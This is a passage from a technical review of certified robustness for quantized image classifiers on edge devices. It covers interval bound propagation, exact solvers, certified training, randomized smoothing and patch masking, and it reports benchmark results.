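If m is positive, no attack within the budget can work on this image, including attacks not yet invented. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, distinguishes two kinds of verifier. A complete verifier computes m exactly, which is NP-complete and can take time exponential in the size of the network. An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on m. A positive bound proves that the image is safe, but if the bound is negative, the image may or may not be safe.

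A deterministic certificate holds without exception, unlike the statistical certificates of randomized smoothing, which carry a small probability of error.

### Why a proof for the float model can fail on the device

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers and ignore rounding, so the function they check differs from the integer network on the device. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020) that a robustness proof for one need not hold for the other.

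Robustness at one precision does not guarantee robustness at a higher or lower one. The value 5/16, for example, rounds to 1/2 with one binary digit after the point, to 1/4 with two digits and to 3/8 with three. If the decision boundary lies between 1/4 and 3/8, the two-digit network gives a different answer from the other two. Giacobbe and colleagues built a network with four hidden neurons in which the two-digit version has an adversarial example, although the one-digit and three-digit versions are provably robust.

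They then measured how often this happens in a trained network. They used MNIST, a dataset of grayscale handwritten digits, and budgets of one or two intensity levels. The table compares exact verdicts for the real-valued network and its integer versions on 244 test images.

| Bits | Robust before rounding only | Robust after rounding only | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% | 73.4% |
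| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 91.8% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 92.2% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 94.3% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 95.5% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from images that the rounded network misclassifies even without an attack. The unrounded network had 94.7% clean accuracy, and rounding to 8 bits lowered both clean and robust accuracy by 2.5 points. Giacobbe and colleagues also used one number format for the whole network, which is coarser than the separate scale per layer that int-8 conversion tools usually choose. The disagreement at 8 bits may well be smaller with a modern tool. But about 3% of the proofs were false for the 8-bit network, and a developer could not tell which.

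Even floating-point rounding can invalidate a robustness proof. Jia and Rinard found adversarial examples for the floating-point version of a network that a verifier had proved robust in exact arithmetic (cited in Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, 2020). *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) points out that conversion typically involves more than rounding the weights, since a tool may rescale them first. The developer therefore has to certify the converted file, with its own scales and rounding rules.

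### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to compute a certificate is interval bound propagation, or IBP. It replaces each number in the network by a range that is certain to contain it, and pushes the ranges through the layers. Each range has a center c and a radius r. At the input, c is the pixel value and r is ε. A layer with weights W and bias b then gives

c′ = W·c + b

r′ = |W|·r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. An input that can move by r can move the sum by |w|·r in either direction, and in the worst case all the inputs push the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same sum to explain why small changes fool a linear model. IBP applies it to every neuron.

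The layer's output lies between c′ − r′ and c′ + r′. An activation function such as ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to both ends gives a valid range for the next layer. After the last layer, the image has a certificate if the lower end for the correct class is above the upper end for every other class. The method multiplies by each weight matrix twice, once for the centers and once for the radii, so it takes about as long as two forward passes.

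Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, extended this to integer arithmetic. An integer layer multiplies its sum by a constant M, rounds down, and clips the result to the range that N bits can hold:

lower = clip(⌊M·(c′ − r′)⌋, 0, 2ᴺ − 1)

upper = clip(⌊M·(c′ + r′)⌋, 0, 2ᴺ − 1)

Rounding down and clipping also preserve order, so the two results still enclose everything the device could compute. The same holds for rounding to the nearest integer and for a nonzero zero point, as long as the calculation copies the device's arithmetic exactly.

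### A worked example

Suppose the last layer of a small integer network has two inputs, 100 and 40. Class A has weights (3, −2) and bias 1. Class B has weights (1, 2) and bias 0. The layer divides its sums by 8 and rounds down. Without an attack, A's sum is 300 − 80 + 1 = 221 and B's is 100 + 80 = 180. The outputs are therefore 27 and 22, and the network predicts A.

| | A, ε = 2 | B, ε = 2 | A, ε = 5 | B, ε = 5 |
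|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 221 | 180 | 221 | 180 |
| Radius | 5 · 2 = 10 | 3 · 2 = 6 | 5 · 5 = 25 | 3 · 5 = 15 |
| Range of the sum | 211 to 231 | 174 to 186 | 196 to 246 | 165 to 195 |
| Divided by 8 | 26.375 to 28.875 | 21.75 to 23.25 | 24.5 to 30.75 | 20.625 to 24.375 |
| Rounded down | 26 to 28 | 21 to 23 | 24 to 30 | 20 to 24 |

If each input can move by 2, A's output is at least 26 and B's is at most 23, so A is certified. If each input can move by 5, A's lower bound before rounding is 24.5, still above B's upper bound of 24.375, but both round down to 24, so the proof fails.

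A is still safe. Its sum reaches 196 only when the inputs are 95 and 45, where B's output is 23. B's sum reaches 195 only when the inputs are 105 and 45, where A's output is 28. The two worst cases can't happen together because they need different values of the first input. IBP doesn't account for this because it bounds each output separately.

One remedy is to bound the difference between the classes directly, as De Palma does for the last layer. A minus B has weights (2, −4) and bias 1, which gives a center of 41 and a radius of 6 · 5 = 30, so A's sum exceeds B's by at least 11. After dividing by 8, the difference is still more than 1. Two numbers more than 1 apart can't round down to the same integer, so the certificate holds.

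With ε = 6, the smallest lead is 41 − 36 = 5, which is positive, so A provably wins in the network without rounding. In the integer network, inputs of 94 and 46 give sums of 191 and 186, but both outputs are 23. The predicted class then depends on how the software breaks ties. If ties go to B, the attack succeeds even though the unrounded network was certified.

### Loose bounds and how to tighten them

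Bounding differences helps only in the last layer. In the hidden layers, IBP still treats every value as if it could vary independently. Suppose two neurons copy the same input x and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but if x can vary by up to 2 in either direction, IBP gives each copy a radius of 2 and the difference a radius of 4.

The errors build up with depth. A neuron with 100 inputs and weights of average size 0.05 multiplies the radius by 5, and five such layers multiply it by up to 3,125. An ordinary network would usually end up with ranges too wide to prove robustness.

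A verifier can tighten the bounds by splitting the input region into pieces. In the example with ε = 5, the first input runs from 95 to 105. For values from 95 to 100, A's output is at least 24 and B's is at most 23. For values from 101 to 105, A's output is at least 26 and B's is at most 24. A's lower bound is above B's upper bound in both pieces, so the proof covers the whole region.

Lechner and colleagues turned this into a complete verifier for integer networks:

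1. Compute the bounds for the region. If they prove that the answer can't change, this region is finished.
2. Otherwise, run PGD inside the region. If it finds an adversarial example, the image is vulnerable.
3. If PGD finds nothing, cut the region in two along its widest input and repeat for both halves.

The procedure must end, because a region contains only finitely many integer inputs. But it could take impractically long, since an image has hundreds or thousands of values to cut. With a limit of 20 seconds per image, cutting helped very little. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale pictures of clothing, it reduced the share of undecided images at ε = 4 from 19.2% to 18.5%.

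### SAT and SMT solvers

Another way to get exact answers is to write the network's arithmetic as a logical formula that is true when an input lies within ε of the image and the network classifies the two differently. A solver then searches for such an input. If it finds one, that input is an adversarial example, and if it proves that none exists, the image is certified.

SAT solvers work on formulas of true-or-false variables. According to Henzinger and colleagues, they can handle reasonably large networks, but only 1-bit ones, which are rare in practice. SMT solvers also support fixed-width integers, so they can represent an 8-bit network exactly, including its rounding and clipping.

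These checks are slow, and they take longer at higher bit widths. Giacobbe and colleagues tested an MNIST network with 890 neurons, counting the 784 inputs. The median check took 18 minutes at 6 bits, 3 hours 41 minutes at 8 bits and almost 9 hours at 10 bits. At the 8-bit pace, a thousand images would take about five months one after another, or eleven days with the 14 solvers they ran in parallel. For a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, the median was 3 hours 39 minutes at 6 bits, and every check from 7 bits upwards reached the 16-hour limit.

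Exact answers are slow to compute, but they are useful for evaluating attacks. An iterated version of FGSM missed about a tenth of the images that the solver had shown to be vulnerable on the 7-bit network, and none on the 10-bit network. This fits the earlier evidence that coarse rounding misleads gradient attacks.

Henzinger and colleagues made the solver much faster by simplifying the formula first. The most useful step was computing interval bounds for each neuron. If the bounds show that a neuron can never go below zero or reach its maximum, the solver can skip those cases. On MNIST, the method settled 81% of the checks with all their improvements and 27% without the interval bounds.

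Their test network had 52,650 weights at 6 bits, about a fifth as many as ResNet-20. When a check finished in time, it took 5 seconds in the median and 90 seconds on average. But the share of images on which it finished fell quickly with the budget:

| Dataset | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 95% | 74% | 56% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 81% | 63% | 41% |

Part of the difficulty may be fundamental. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. Computer scientists believe this is harder than verifying real-valued networks, which is NP-complete. The proof uses extremely wide integers and allows more complicated requirements than robustness, so it doesn't directly apply to checking an 8-bit classifier. No solver here can handle anything close to a realistic camera model.

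### Training on the bounds

A network certifies well only if training keeps its bounds narrow. Certified training does this by computing the loss from the bounds. It usually uses the lower bound on the correct class's score and the upper bounds on all the others, as if the worst case for every class happened at once. The resulting loss is at least as high as any attack could make it.

Lechner and colleagues use a simpler loss for integer networks. For every wrong class whose upper bound reaches the correct class's lower bound, they add the overlap to the loss. In the worked example with ε = 6, A's lower bound is 23 and B's upper bound is 24, so the loss is 1. The straight-through estimator again passes gradients through the rounding.

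Training at the full ε from the start fails because the bounds of an untrained network are enormous, and the easiest way to shrink them is for the network to ignore the image. Kaur, Xiao and Salekin (2024) report in *VeriCompress* that a fixed ε leads to a trivial model. The standard remedy is to begin with ordinary training and then raise ε slowly. For CIFAR-10, De Palma trains for one epoch on clean images, raises ε from zero to its target over the next 80, and keeps it there until epoch 160 or 260.

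Lechner and colleagues trained for far longer. They ran 5 million steps with 512 images per step, which is more than 42,000 epochs on MNIST's 60,000 training images. After 5,000 steps of ordinary training, they raised ε linearly from 0 to 4. The networks are small enough for a single GPU, but training is unlikely to be quick.

In low-precision networks, clipping can stop training from narrowing a neuron's bounds. Suppose a neuron normally outputs 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, but its bounds run from −300 to 540. Clipping turns the bounds into 0 and 255. If a small change to the weights lowers the upper bound from 540 to 530, the clipped value is still 255, so the gradient is zero and training gets no signal to narrow the range. This doesn't happen in a floating-point network with ReLU, which has no ceiling, so the upper bound keeps its gradient.

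Lechner and colleagues found this saturation in their failed runs, even though the same neurons stayed within range during normal inference. A wider range would avoid the clipping but make the rounding steps larger, because the same 8 bits would have to cover it. They suggest adapting the ranges to the bounds during training, whereas conversion tools usually set each range from the activations of ordinary images.

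### Certified accuracy of 8-bit networks

The table gives Lechner and colleagues' results. The budget ε is in intensity levels, so ε = 4 means 4/255, half the usual 8/255. Weight decay pulls all the weights towards zero during training.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Certified, ε = 1 | Certified, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10, weight decay 0.0001 | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
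| CIFAR-10, weight decay 0.00005 | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-10, weight decay 0.00001 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

A budget of 4 levels is very small for MNIST, so the result there is less impressive than it looks. The usual benchmarks allow changes of 0.1 or 0.3 of the pixel range, which is about 25 or 76 levels. The MNIST network also has over 3 million weights, too many for most microcontrollers, while the Fashion-MNIST network has under a million.

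Lechner and colleagues report a large improvement over the SMT solvers, for instance from 53% to 95.6% on MNIST at ε = 4. The improvement is probably real, but the comparison is loose. The older figures seem to be the numbers of images on which the solver reached any verdict, and they come from different networks that had not been trained to be certifiable.

The method failed on CIFAR-10. Every setting gave either a network with reasonable accuracy and no certificates, or a network that misclassified at least 60% of clean images. Larger networks had reasonable accuracy but no certificates on all three datasets. The paper therefore doesn't offer a way to train a useful certified 8-bit model for products that use color photographs.

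### The best results in floating point

Certified training of floating-point networks has got much further. The best recent methods no longer train on the bounds alone. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, combine them with a PGD attack and a teacher network:

(1 − α) · KL(T(x) ‖ S(x + δ)) + α · L_bounds

The first term is the teacher-matching part of the robust distillation loss described earlier. The second is the loss on the interval bounds, and α sets the balance between them. As α falls, clean accuracy rises. Certified accuracy also rises at first, then drops steeply once the bounds have too little influence.

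De Palma's method, CC-Dist, also learns from an adversarially trained teacher, but compares activations in the layer before the output. On CIFAR-10, it gives the bounds a weight of only 1% at 2/255 and 50% at 8/255. SortNet, an older method, uses an architecture that cannot enlarge an L∞ change to its input.

| Dataset | ε | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | Melis and colleagues | 98.9% | 94.0% |
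| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.6% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 | Melis and colleagues | 40.1% | 28.2% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 | 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.6% | 14.1% |

Small differences in this table mean little. When Melis and colleagues ran CC-Dist themselves at 2/255, it certified only 59.8% of the images, and they acknowledge that more tuning might have closed the gap. De Palma says he tuned his settings on the same images he used for final evaluation, as is common in this field, so the figures are probably a little optimistic.

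The gains are also smaller at the larger perturbation budget. At 2/255, plain IBP training certifies 56.0%, and the new methods add about 9 percentage points. At 8/255, plain IBP training certifies 35.3%, and Melis and colleagues add half a point. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at this budget. SortNet does better, but its unusual operations may not run well on an edge accelerator.

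Better verifiers would not help much at 8/255. Melis and colleagues' student network had 36.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than a point above its certified accuracy, so almost every image without a certificate is vulnerable or misclassified. The adversarially trained teacher had higher clean accuracy (73.6%) and higher accuracy under AutoAttack (42.0%), but practically no certificates. The verifier failed on each of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. Developers who harden a model with PGD, as most would for an edge product, therefore can't expect to certify it afterwards.

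The networks in these two works are also large for their task. Their seven-layer architecture has about 17 million weights for CIFAR-10, most of them in one fully connected layer. Kaur and colleagues reduce network size by compressing during certified training. Their method, VeriCompress, starts with a random part of a large network, trains it on bounds while ε grows, and regularly switches off the filters and neurons with the smallest weights. It can activate others in their place, which lets it search for a good network shape within a fixed number of weights. On a Pixel 6 phone, the compressed models needed 5 to 8 times less memory and 2 to 4 times less inference time than the networks they came from. Compared with two earlier methods that prune a network after robust training, their accuracy was on average 15.1 points higher and their certified accuracy 9.8 points higher.

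None of these models uses integer arithmetic. A plausible way to get a certified int-8 model is to train it in floating point with one of these methods, convert it, and compute integer bounds on the converted model. Because training has already made the bounds narrow, 8-bit rounding might invalidate few certificates. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 2/255, the result is very unlikely to be worse than that of direct integer training. But most of the certificates at that budget depend on slow verifiers that assume real arithmetic, and fast interval bounds alone would probably confirm fewer.

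### What the developer pays and what the proof covers

All the extra work happens before the product ships. De Palma's training runs took from about 5 hours on one GPU for CIFAR-10 to 4 days for the reduced ImageNet, and verification took from under 8 hours to 12 days. The device then runs an ordinary network, with one forward pass per decision and no additional memory. The only drawback for the user is lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the model misclassifies nearly half of all unaltered images.

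The proofs cover the test images and inputs close to them, but a doorbell camera will never capture exactly those images. If 600 of 1,000 test images have certificates, roughly 60% of new images should be equally safe, give or take 3 points for sampling error, provided they resemble the test set. The share may be much lower for images taken at night or through a scratched lens. The certificates also don't cover stickers or blur.

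The proof also assumes that the chip does the same arithmetic as the verifier's model. A different rounding rule in one accelerated layer is enough to invalidate the proof. The developer should check that the board and the verifier's model output identical integers on many images, since agreement on the predicted class is too weak a test.

In principle, the device could also compute interval bounds for each new image. If an attacker has moved an image by at most ε, the original is within ε of the received image, so a certificate for the received image guarantees that the attack hasn't changed the answer. This check needs no label, but it would take about two more forward passes and a processor that can handle the wider ranges. It would also raise many false alarms, since at ε = 4 Lechner and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST network lacks a certificate for nearly a third of the clean images it classifies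 correctly.

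## Certifying by repeated inference: randomized smoothing and patch masking

Randomized smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of an image, takes the majority answer, and uses the size of the majority to prove how much an attacker would have to alter the image to change that answer. Unlike interval bounds, it doesn't need access to the network's internals, so it works with any architecture and with int8 models. The drawback is that a single image can require 100,000 forward passes.

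### How noise leads to a proof

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from an ordinary classifier f, called the base classifier, and define a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = argmax_c P( f(x + n) = c ), with n ~ N(0, σ²I)

Randomized smoothing adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every color value. When σ = 0.25, the standard deviation is about 64 intensity levels out of 255, far larger than the attacks the noise protects against.

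Suppose f answers A on a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half. Then g answers A for every image within an L2 distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for a share of 50%, 1 for 84.1% and 2 for 97.7%. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and an attack δ moves the whole cloud. The defender knows only that A has a share p of the original cloud, so the proof must assume the worst possible arrangement of A's region. In the worst case, A holds exactly the points whose probability falls by the largest factor after the move, which are those furthest in the direction opposite to δ. The boundary of A is then a flat surface at right angles to δ. Cohen and colleagues prove this with an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma from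 statistics.

Measured along δ, the cloud is an ordinary bell curve, and the boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations ahead of the image. The attack uses up ‖δ‖/σ of them, which leaves A with a share of at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

A is guaranteed more than half of the copies as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). In the example, A keeps at least 68% of the copies under an attack of size 0.2, and at least about half under an attack of size 0.32.

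Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because a base classifier with that worst-case boundary could exist. Knowing the runner-up's share can help, though. If A has 60% and its strongest rival only 10%, the full version of the theorem,

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

certifies 0.19, while the simple formula certifies 0.06. Cohen and colleagues use the simple one because the remaining votes usually go to a single rival. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2023), in *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness*, found that an older bound beats the simple formula when the top two classes don't hold nearly all the votes.

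### Predicting and certifying

The true share p is unknown, so both using the smoothed classifier and certifying it rely on samples.

To predict, the device classifies n noisy copies of the input and compares the vote counts of the top two classes. It returns the leading class only if a fair coin would very rarely produce a lead that large, and otherwise abstains. With a failure probability of 0.001, eleven copies are enough if they all agree. If 100 copies split between two classes, the leader needs 67 votes.

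Certifying also requires a lower confidence bound on p. Cohen and colleagues first use 100 copies to guess the leading class, then draw fresh copies to measure its share. Using the same copies for both steps would favor whichever class got lucky. If all n fresh copies agree, the bound is

p ≥ α^(1/n)

where α is the failure probability. A class with a smaller true share would win all n votes with a probability below α.

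The table shows this best case for σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. The times are based on 36 ms and 245 ms per pass, the figures for Huckelberry and colleagues' fastest and slowest boards. They exclude the 100 copies used for the guess.

| Copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on p | Radius | At 36 ms | At 245 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.1% | under 0.001 | 0.4 s | 2.5 s |
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.38 | 3.6 s | 25 s |
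| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 | 36 s | 4 minutes |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 0.80 | 6 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.95 | 1 hour | 7 hours |

Running a thousand times as many passes increases the radius only two and a half times. No microcontroller can certify every frame this way, but it rarely has to, because the developer can certify the test images on a workstation to learn how robust the smoothed classifier is. The device then only has to make predictions.

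Prediction needs fewer copies. Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, tested different numbers of copies on an int-8 CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.25. With 100 copies, the classifier was right on 73% of images and abstained on 15%. With 1,000 copies it was right on 77% and abstained on 5%, and with 10,000 the figures were 80% and 2%. Even 100 copies take 3.6 seconds on the fastest board, and a visitor may leave the camera's view in that time.

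Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can also make the classifier abstain most of the time by staying just within the certified radius and splitting the votes almost evenly. If a doorbell treats an abstention as "nobody there", the attacker goes undetected. It would be safer for the doorbell to report a person or classify another picture.

### The accuracy lost to noise

Smoothing works only if the base classifier recognizes images under heavy noise, which an ordinary network doesn't. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) smoothed a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.5. It classified 63.4% of unattacked images correctly after training on equally noisy images, but 8.4% after training on clean ones. Training on noise needs no attack steps, so it takes about as much computation as ordinary training.

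Noise also destroys detail that the classifier needs. The table comes from *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022), which certified 500 CIFAR-10 images using 70,000 to 99,000 noisy copies of each. Radii are L2 distances, and "clean" is the accuracy at radius 0, with abstentions counted as errors.

| σ | Clean | Certified at 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.75 |
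|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77.8% | 69.0% | 52.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 62.2% | 54.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% | 13.4% |
| 1.00 | 42.8% | 40.6% | 37.4% | 31.0% | 21.4% |

More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The zeros for σ = 0.25 result from the limited number of samples, since even perfect agreement among 100,000 copies certifies a radius of only 0.95. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50 reached 67% clean accuracy at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

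Chen and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with MACER, which directly maximizes the certified radius. At σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0, the network certified 33% of images, while the one that Lin, Mazumder and colleagues trained on plain noise certified 22%. But MACER made training forty times slower on Cullen and colleagues' system, so it takes far more computation than seven-step adversarial training.

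The certificates suit L2 budgets much better than L∞ ones. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, give the conversion: the L∞ radius is the L2 radius divided by √d, where d is the number of input values. Covering 8/255 on CIFAR-10 therefore takes an L2 radius of

(8/255) · √3072 ≈ 1.74

The best smoothing result near that radius is 21.4%, compared with 35–40% for the best networks trained on interval bounds or built to limit L∞ changes. At 2/255 the required radius is 0.43. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 certifies somewhere between 52% and 69% at this radius, and the best interval-trained network certifies 65% at 2/255. Smoothing is competitive at the small L∞ budget but clearly worse at the usual one.

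Larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 3 by 3 block of a 96 by 96 image leaves a 32 by 32 image with a third of the noise, so a σ of 0.75 on the large image does about as much harm as 0.25 on the small one. The certified L2 radius can therefore be three times as large. The certified L∞ radius stays the same, because it is the L2 radius divided by √d, which is also three times as large.

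### Using fewer passes

Chen and colleagues set the number of copies separately for each image. Their method, input-specific sampling, works like this:

1. Before certifying anything, compute a table of how many copies each value of p requires if the radius may fall by at most a chosen amount, such as 0.05, compared with using 100,000 copies.
2. Run 1,000 noisy copies of the image and compute a confidence interval for p.
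3. Look up both ends of the interval, take the larger number, and run that many copies in total.

Images with p near 1 get the most copies, because their radius still grows noticeably with more samples. Images with p below one half can't be certified, so they get no further copies.

On ImageNet with σ = 1.0, the method cut the time for 500 images from 962 to 250 minutes on one graphics card. On CIFAR-10, it needed about 22,000 copies per image to keep the loss to at most 0.05, and 11,000 to 15,000 to keep it to at most 0.10. At 22,000 copies, one image would still take 13 minutes on the fastest microcontroller board and an hour and a half on the slowest.

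Giving every image 22,400 noisy copies certifies more images at some radii than input-specific sampling does. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, it certified 52.0% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 49.4% for input-specific sampling. Input-specific sampling is best at preserving large radii, which matter for the average radius that researchers report. But a product usually has one fixed perturbation budget, and measuring a radius beyond it wastes inference passes.

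With a fixed budget ε, the tester only has to show that p exceeds Φ(ε/σ). For σ = 0.25, that threshold is 84.1% at ε = 0.25 and 97.7% at ε = 0.5. If all copies agree, 40 are enough for the first and 301 for the second, which take 1.4 and 11 seconds on the fastest board. Images with less agreement need more copies, so it helps to keep sampling until the answer is clear. A confidence sequence, which is a bound that holds at every moment during sampling, allows this early stopping, whereas stopping an ordinary test as soon as it looks good would break the guarantee.

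Lin, Mazumder and colleagues timed such a method on CIFAR-10 with a server graphics card. It took 1.2 seconds per image, compared with 9.8 seconds for ordinary smoothing, and its certified accuracy was within a point of ordinary smoothing's at every radius. Input-specific sampling took 6.6 seconds, a much smaller gain than Chen and colleagues reported. For most developers, early stopping is probably the best way to reduce the number of passes, because it keeps the guarantee and needs no change to the network.

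### Reusing samples after compression

As with interval bounds, a certificate for the float model doesn't cover the int8 version. Recertifying 1,000 images with 100,000 copies each takes another 100 million passes. Kumari and colleagues mention Incremental Randomized Smoothing, which reuses information from the original model's certification.

The saving is possible because two similar networks rarely disagree. If the float model answers A on at least a share p of noisy copies, and the int-8 model gives a different answer on at most a share ζ, then the int-8 model answers A on at least p − ζ. Bounding a small disagreement rate takes few samples. If the models agree on all of 1,400 copies, ζ is below 0.5% with 99.9% confidence. If the float model has a p of 99% and a radius of 0.58, the int-8 model then has a p of at least 98.5% and a radius of 0.54. The failure probabilities of the two bounds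 add up to 0.002.

To do this, the developer has to store the float model's answers and the random seeds, so that both networks see identical noise. If the networks disagree often, for example after heavy pruning, most certificates shrink a lot and starting again makes more sense.

### Laplace-bridged smoothing

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues try to avoid the noisy passes. Their method runs the network once on the clean image, computes the Jacobian of the second-to-last layer with respect to the input, and treats the network as linear around the image. Under that assumption, normally distributed noise on the input produces normally distributed noise on the logits, and a formula gives its size. A further approximation turns this into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities that add up to 1. The method draws 100,000 such sets, counts how often each class leads,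 and puts the result into the formula for R. Each draw is only ten numbers on CIFAR-10, so it takes far less time than a forward pass.

They tested it on two edge computers. The times are seconds per CIFAR-10 image.

| Device | Network | Ordinary smoothing | Laplace-bridged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | ResNet-110 | 91.8 | 2.8 |
| Jetson Orin Nano | SqueezeNet | 33.3 | 1.2 |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | SqueezeNet | 690.9 | 1.4 |
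| Raspberry Pi 4 | ShuffleNet | 240.2 | 0.9 |

The method is fast, but its certificates are not believable. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical L2 length of about 28, and a network is far from linear over that distance. The confidence bound accounts only for the random draws from the Dirichlet distribution, not for the approximation error. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues prove that this last approximation is close when the noise on the logits is small, but their bound contains an unknown constant and is not used to calculate the radius.

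In their own results, the method reports 85.4% certified accuracy at radius 0 for a network trained without noise, while ordinary smoothing, which measures the shares directly, finds 8.4%. The smoothed classifier therefore gets most images wrong, so the 85.4% can't be its accuracy. The method's figures can't describe the unsmoothed network either, because they include 81.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, yet Costa and Pinto made an ordinary int-8 CIFAR-10 model misclassify 94% of attacked images with an average L2 change of only 0.26. A developer shouldn't count these figures as certified accuracy.

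### Smoothing with integers only

Ordinary smoothing adds floating-point noise, which some edge accelerators can't handle. Lin, Lou and colleagues therefore built an integer version, IntRS. It draws whole-number noise from a discrete Gaussian distribution, in which the probability of the value k is proportional to

exp( −k² / 2σ² )

where σ is now in intensity levels. The radius formula stays the same, except that Φ⁻¹ comes from the discrete distribution and the device looks it up in a table. Training adds the same kind of noise and simulates 8-bit rounding.

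Their CIFAR-10 network was the microcontroller-sized ResNet-20. The table compares its certified accuracy in floating point and int-8.

| σ | Radius 0.25, float | Radius 0.25, int-8 | Radius 0.5, float | Radius 0.5, int-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 59% | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 61% | 44% | 42% |
| 0.50 | 54% | 52% | 43% | 39% |
| 1.00 | 39% | 35% | 33% | 28% |

Quantization lowers certified accuracy by one or two percentage points at σ = 0.25 and by about five at σ = 1.00. The absolute figures may be slightly too high. Lin, Lou and colleagues describe certified accuracy as a share of the whole test set, but the denominator in their formula excludes images on which the method abstained.

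On a desktop processor, 100,000 passes took 56 seconds in int-8 and 194 seconds in floating point. On an iPhone 11, the floating-point version took over 8 minutes per image. The reported speedup on mobile devices is four- to fivefold, so the int-8 version would need about two minutes. The speedup comes from int-8 arithmetic, which most edge products already use.

Rounding ordinary Gaussian noise does not seem to make a rigorous proof difficult, although Lin, Lou and colleagues argue that it would. For a whole-number pixel value, adding noise and then rounding gives the same result as adding rounded noise. The rounding can therefore count as the first step of the base classifier, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any base classifier. In Lin, Lou and colleagues' experiments, rounded noise did much worse than discrete noise at σ = 1.00 (19% against 35% at radius 0.25). But rounding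 to whole levels changes almost nothing when the noise is that large, so the gap probably comes from something else in the training or the conversion.

Three practical problems matter more:

- **Overflow.** A pixel value of 200 plus noise of 80 makes 280, which wraps around to 24 in unsigned 8-bit arithmetic and turns a bright pixel dark. The device should add in 16 bits and clip the result to the range from 0 to 255, and training should clip in the same way.
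- **Generating the noise.** The sampler that Lin, Lou and colleagues used took more than three minutes for one batch of training images, so they drew the noise in advance and shuffled it. A device could instead draw a random integer and look up the noise value in a table. The random integers need enough bits, because small errors in the table's probabilities add up over 3,072 color values. In the worst case, 16-bit integers make the proof worthless, while 32-bit integers keep the total error near 0.0002.
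- **Stored noise.** A hundred noise patterns for CIFAR-10 images take about 0.6 MB at two bytes per value, so a device could ship with them. But an attacker who reads out the firmware can then design an image against exactly those patterns. The confidence bound assumes noise that doesn't depend on the image, so the device has to draw it afresh.

### Certificates against patches

Randomized smoothing doesn't protect against stickers. A 14-by-14-pixel patch contains 588 color values, and changing them all from black to white is an L2 change of about 24, while smoothing rarely certifies changes larger than 2 on small images. But a patch sits in one place, so the device can remove the attack by covering that place.

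*PatchCleanser* (2021) turns this into a proof for any image classifier without knowing where the patch is. It uses a set of square masks, placed so that any patch up to a chosen size fits completely under at least one of them. The device then classifies an image in up to two rounds:

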